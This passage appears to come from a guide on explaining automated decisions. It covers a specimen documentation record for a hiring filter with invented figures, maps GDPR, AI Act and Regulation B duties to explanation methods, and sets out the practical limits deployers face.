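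A platform can test its explanation by checking whether the controls it describes work. Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using data from more than 20,000 volunteers. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and the dislike button only 12%. A user told that her dislikes shape the feed would probably expect the button to prevent many more.

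### A record for each system

The organisation should write down its answers to the six questions, because staff change and suppliers update their models. The ICO's *Documentation* suggests recording, among other things, why the organisation chose the model, which explanation tools it uses, how each version differs from the last and who is responsible. Much of this can fit on one page. The example below uses invented figures for the hiring filter.

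| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Let rejected applicants check their data and contest the result |
| Method | Shapley values for six groups of inputs, using all 64 combinations; one counterfactual, confirmed by rerunning the model |
| Version | RankFit 4.2, of 3 March 2026; we keep a working copy for three years |
| Baseline and settings | 200 applicants for similar jobs who scored 50 to 55; cut-off 50 |
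| Test results | Replacing the two leading groups with baseline values lifted 431 of 500 rejected applicants (86%) over the cut-off; replacing two random groups lifted 118 (24%). Retraining changed the leading reason for 45 (9%). |
| Known limits | Doesn't show how inputs combine; no tests yet on CVs translated from another language |
| Wording shown to people | "You scored 44 and our cut-off is 50. The main reason was team experience. Our system recorded that you manage 8 people. With 15, you would have scored 52." |
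| Owner and review date | Head of recruitment; 1 March 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the model |

The 86% in the test results would mean little without the random groups for comparison, because replacing any two groups might have lifted most people over the cut-off. The record should include the letter's exact wording, because a faithful calculation can still be described in a misleading way. For example, the test results would not support a letter that said "you lack leadership skills".

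### What the rules require and what the methods return

Even an organisation that answers all six questions well will fall short of some rules.

| What the rule requires | What the best method returns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15: the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Contributions and counterfactuals from the exact version of the model | A way for her to verify them |
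| AI Act, Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The output, its main inputs and a log | How the human reviewer weighed the output |
| AI Act, Article 86, where a language model contributed | Written reasoning, citations and reruns | Influences that the reasoning leaves out |
| AI Act, Article 13: output that the deployer can interpret | What a score or confidence figure means on average | The reason for one result, if the supplier gives no access |
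| US Regulation B: accurate principal reasons | A ranking of inputs or groups of inputs | A single correct baseline, since different ones can change the ranking |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27: main parameters and the reasons for their importance | Signals and weights | Why this post reached this user |

SHAP, counterfactuals and heatmaps explain a model's output, but a credit officer or recruiter may have shaped the decision the affected person receives. The ICO expects organisations to explain how and why a person reached a judgement with an AI system's help. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center reads Article 86 similarly, and adds that the deployer should disclose whether the human reviewer could correct the system and whether they did.

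Asking the reviewer may not solve this, because people also give unfaithful explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of the shoppers mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

An experiment can measure the system's influence better than an interview can. Suppose software recommends refusing 400 loan applications, and the bank hides the recommendation from its officers in a random half of the cases. If they refuse 150 of the 200 applicants when they see the recommendation and 110 of the 200 when they don't, it led to about 40 extra refusals. Under the manual from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, a rating of low, medium or high is precise enough, so the bank could describe the influence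 as "medium". But the figure is an average, so an applicant can't tell from it whether she was one of the 40.

**Deployers without access to the model.** An insurer that buys a pricing system from another company still has to answer its customers' Article 86 requests. The same manual recommends answering within a month, as under the GDPR, which the insurer can't do if the supplier takes longer than that to provide the necessary information.

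A deployer that can only send inputs and receive scores can still search for counterfactuals. Computing the Shapley values in the specimen record would take 64 combinations for each of 200 baseline applicants, or 12,800 runs. At one cent per run, that would cost €128 per rejected applicant, while twenty reruns to find a counterfactual would cost 20 cents. Using one baseline applicant instead of 200 would cut the cost of the Shapley values to 64 cents, but the reasons would then depend heavily on who that applicant was.

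The supplier may also limit the number of runs, because outsiders can combine many explanations to reconstruct its model, a risk that Phillips and colleagues discuss. Before signing, a deployer should therefore negotiate for enough test runs, advance notice of new versions, a deadline for the supplier to answer questions, and permission to pass the answers on to affected people. A small employer may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, and the AI Act doesn't clearly require the supplier to agree to them.

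In 2021, Phillips and colleagues described measures of an explanation's meaningfulness and accuracy as unfinished work. The AI Act still sets no threshold for either. BEUC warns that without official guidelines, the right to an explanation could become a formality.

Both BEUC and the Austrian manual judge an explanation by whether the person can use it to exercise her rights. A company can test this before it sends any letters, without waiting for the guidelines. It could give 100 volunteers the CV of a fictional applicant who manages 18 people, along with a rejection letter from a system that read the number as 8. If 70 found the error when the letter said "our system recorded that you manage 8 people", but only 10 when it said "insufficient leadership experience", the company would know to send the first letter. The test measures only whether people can use the explanation, so the company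 also needs to check that team size lowered the score.

### Whether organisations need to open the model at all

Some of these gaps may matter less than they seem to. Courts and public offices have long had to give reasons for their decisions, and people can assess those reasons without knowing how the decision-maker's brain produced them. On this view, the law requires a justification: the facts, the standard the organisation applied and why the facts fail to meet it. An organisation can provide this without examining the model's internal workings. The ICO supports this view to some extent, describing the primary aim of an explanation as "justifying a particular result" to the person affected. That includes showing that the organisation designed and used the system responsibly. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center likewise thinks people need only a rough description of how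 the algorithm works, not the code.

The argument is convincing when a rule decides the case. If the income limit is €1,450 and the claimant's household earned €1,520, the refusal is correct whatever the language model computed while drafting the letter. An explanation of the model's internal values would give her nothing she could use in an appeal.

A justification is much weaker when the score itself decides. No law or company policy requires a warehouse manager to have led 15 people, so the employer can't justify a rejection by pointing to a team of 8 unless the team size actually lowered the score. Accepting other applicants with teams of 8 would also contradict that justification. A plausible reason can also hide an unlawful one, such as a penalty for maternity leave. Both the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it, and US Regulation B require the real reasons.

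An organisation can tell which kind of decision it has made by asking whether it could defend the result if the model had never existed. The benefits office could, because the income limit would still apply. The employer could do so only if a recruiter had read the application, judged it by criteria set in advance and written down her reasons before seeing the score.
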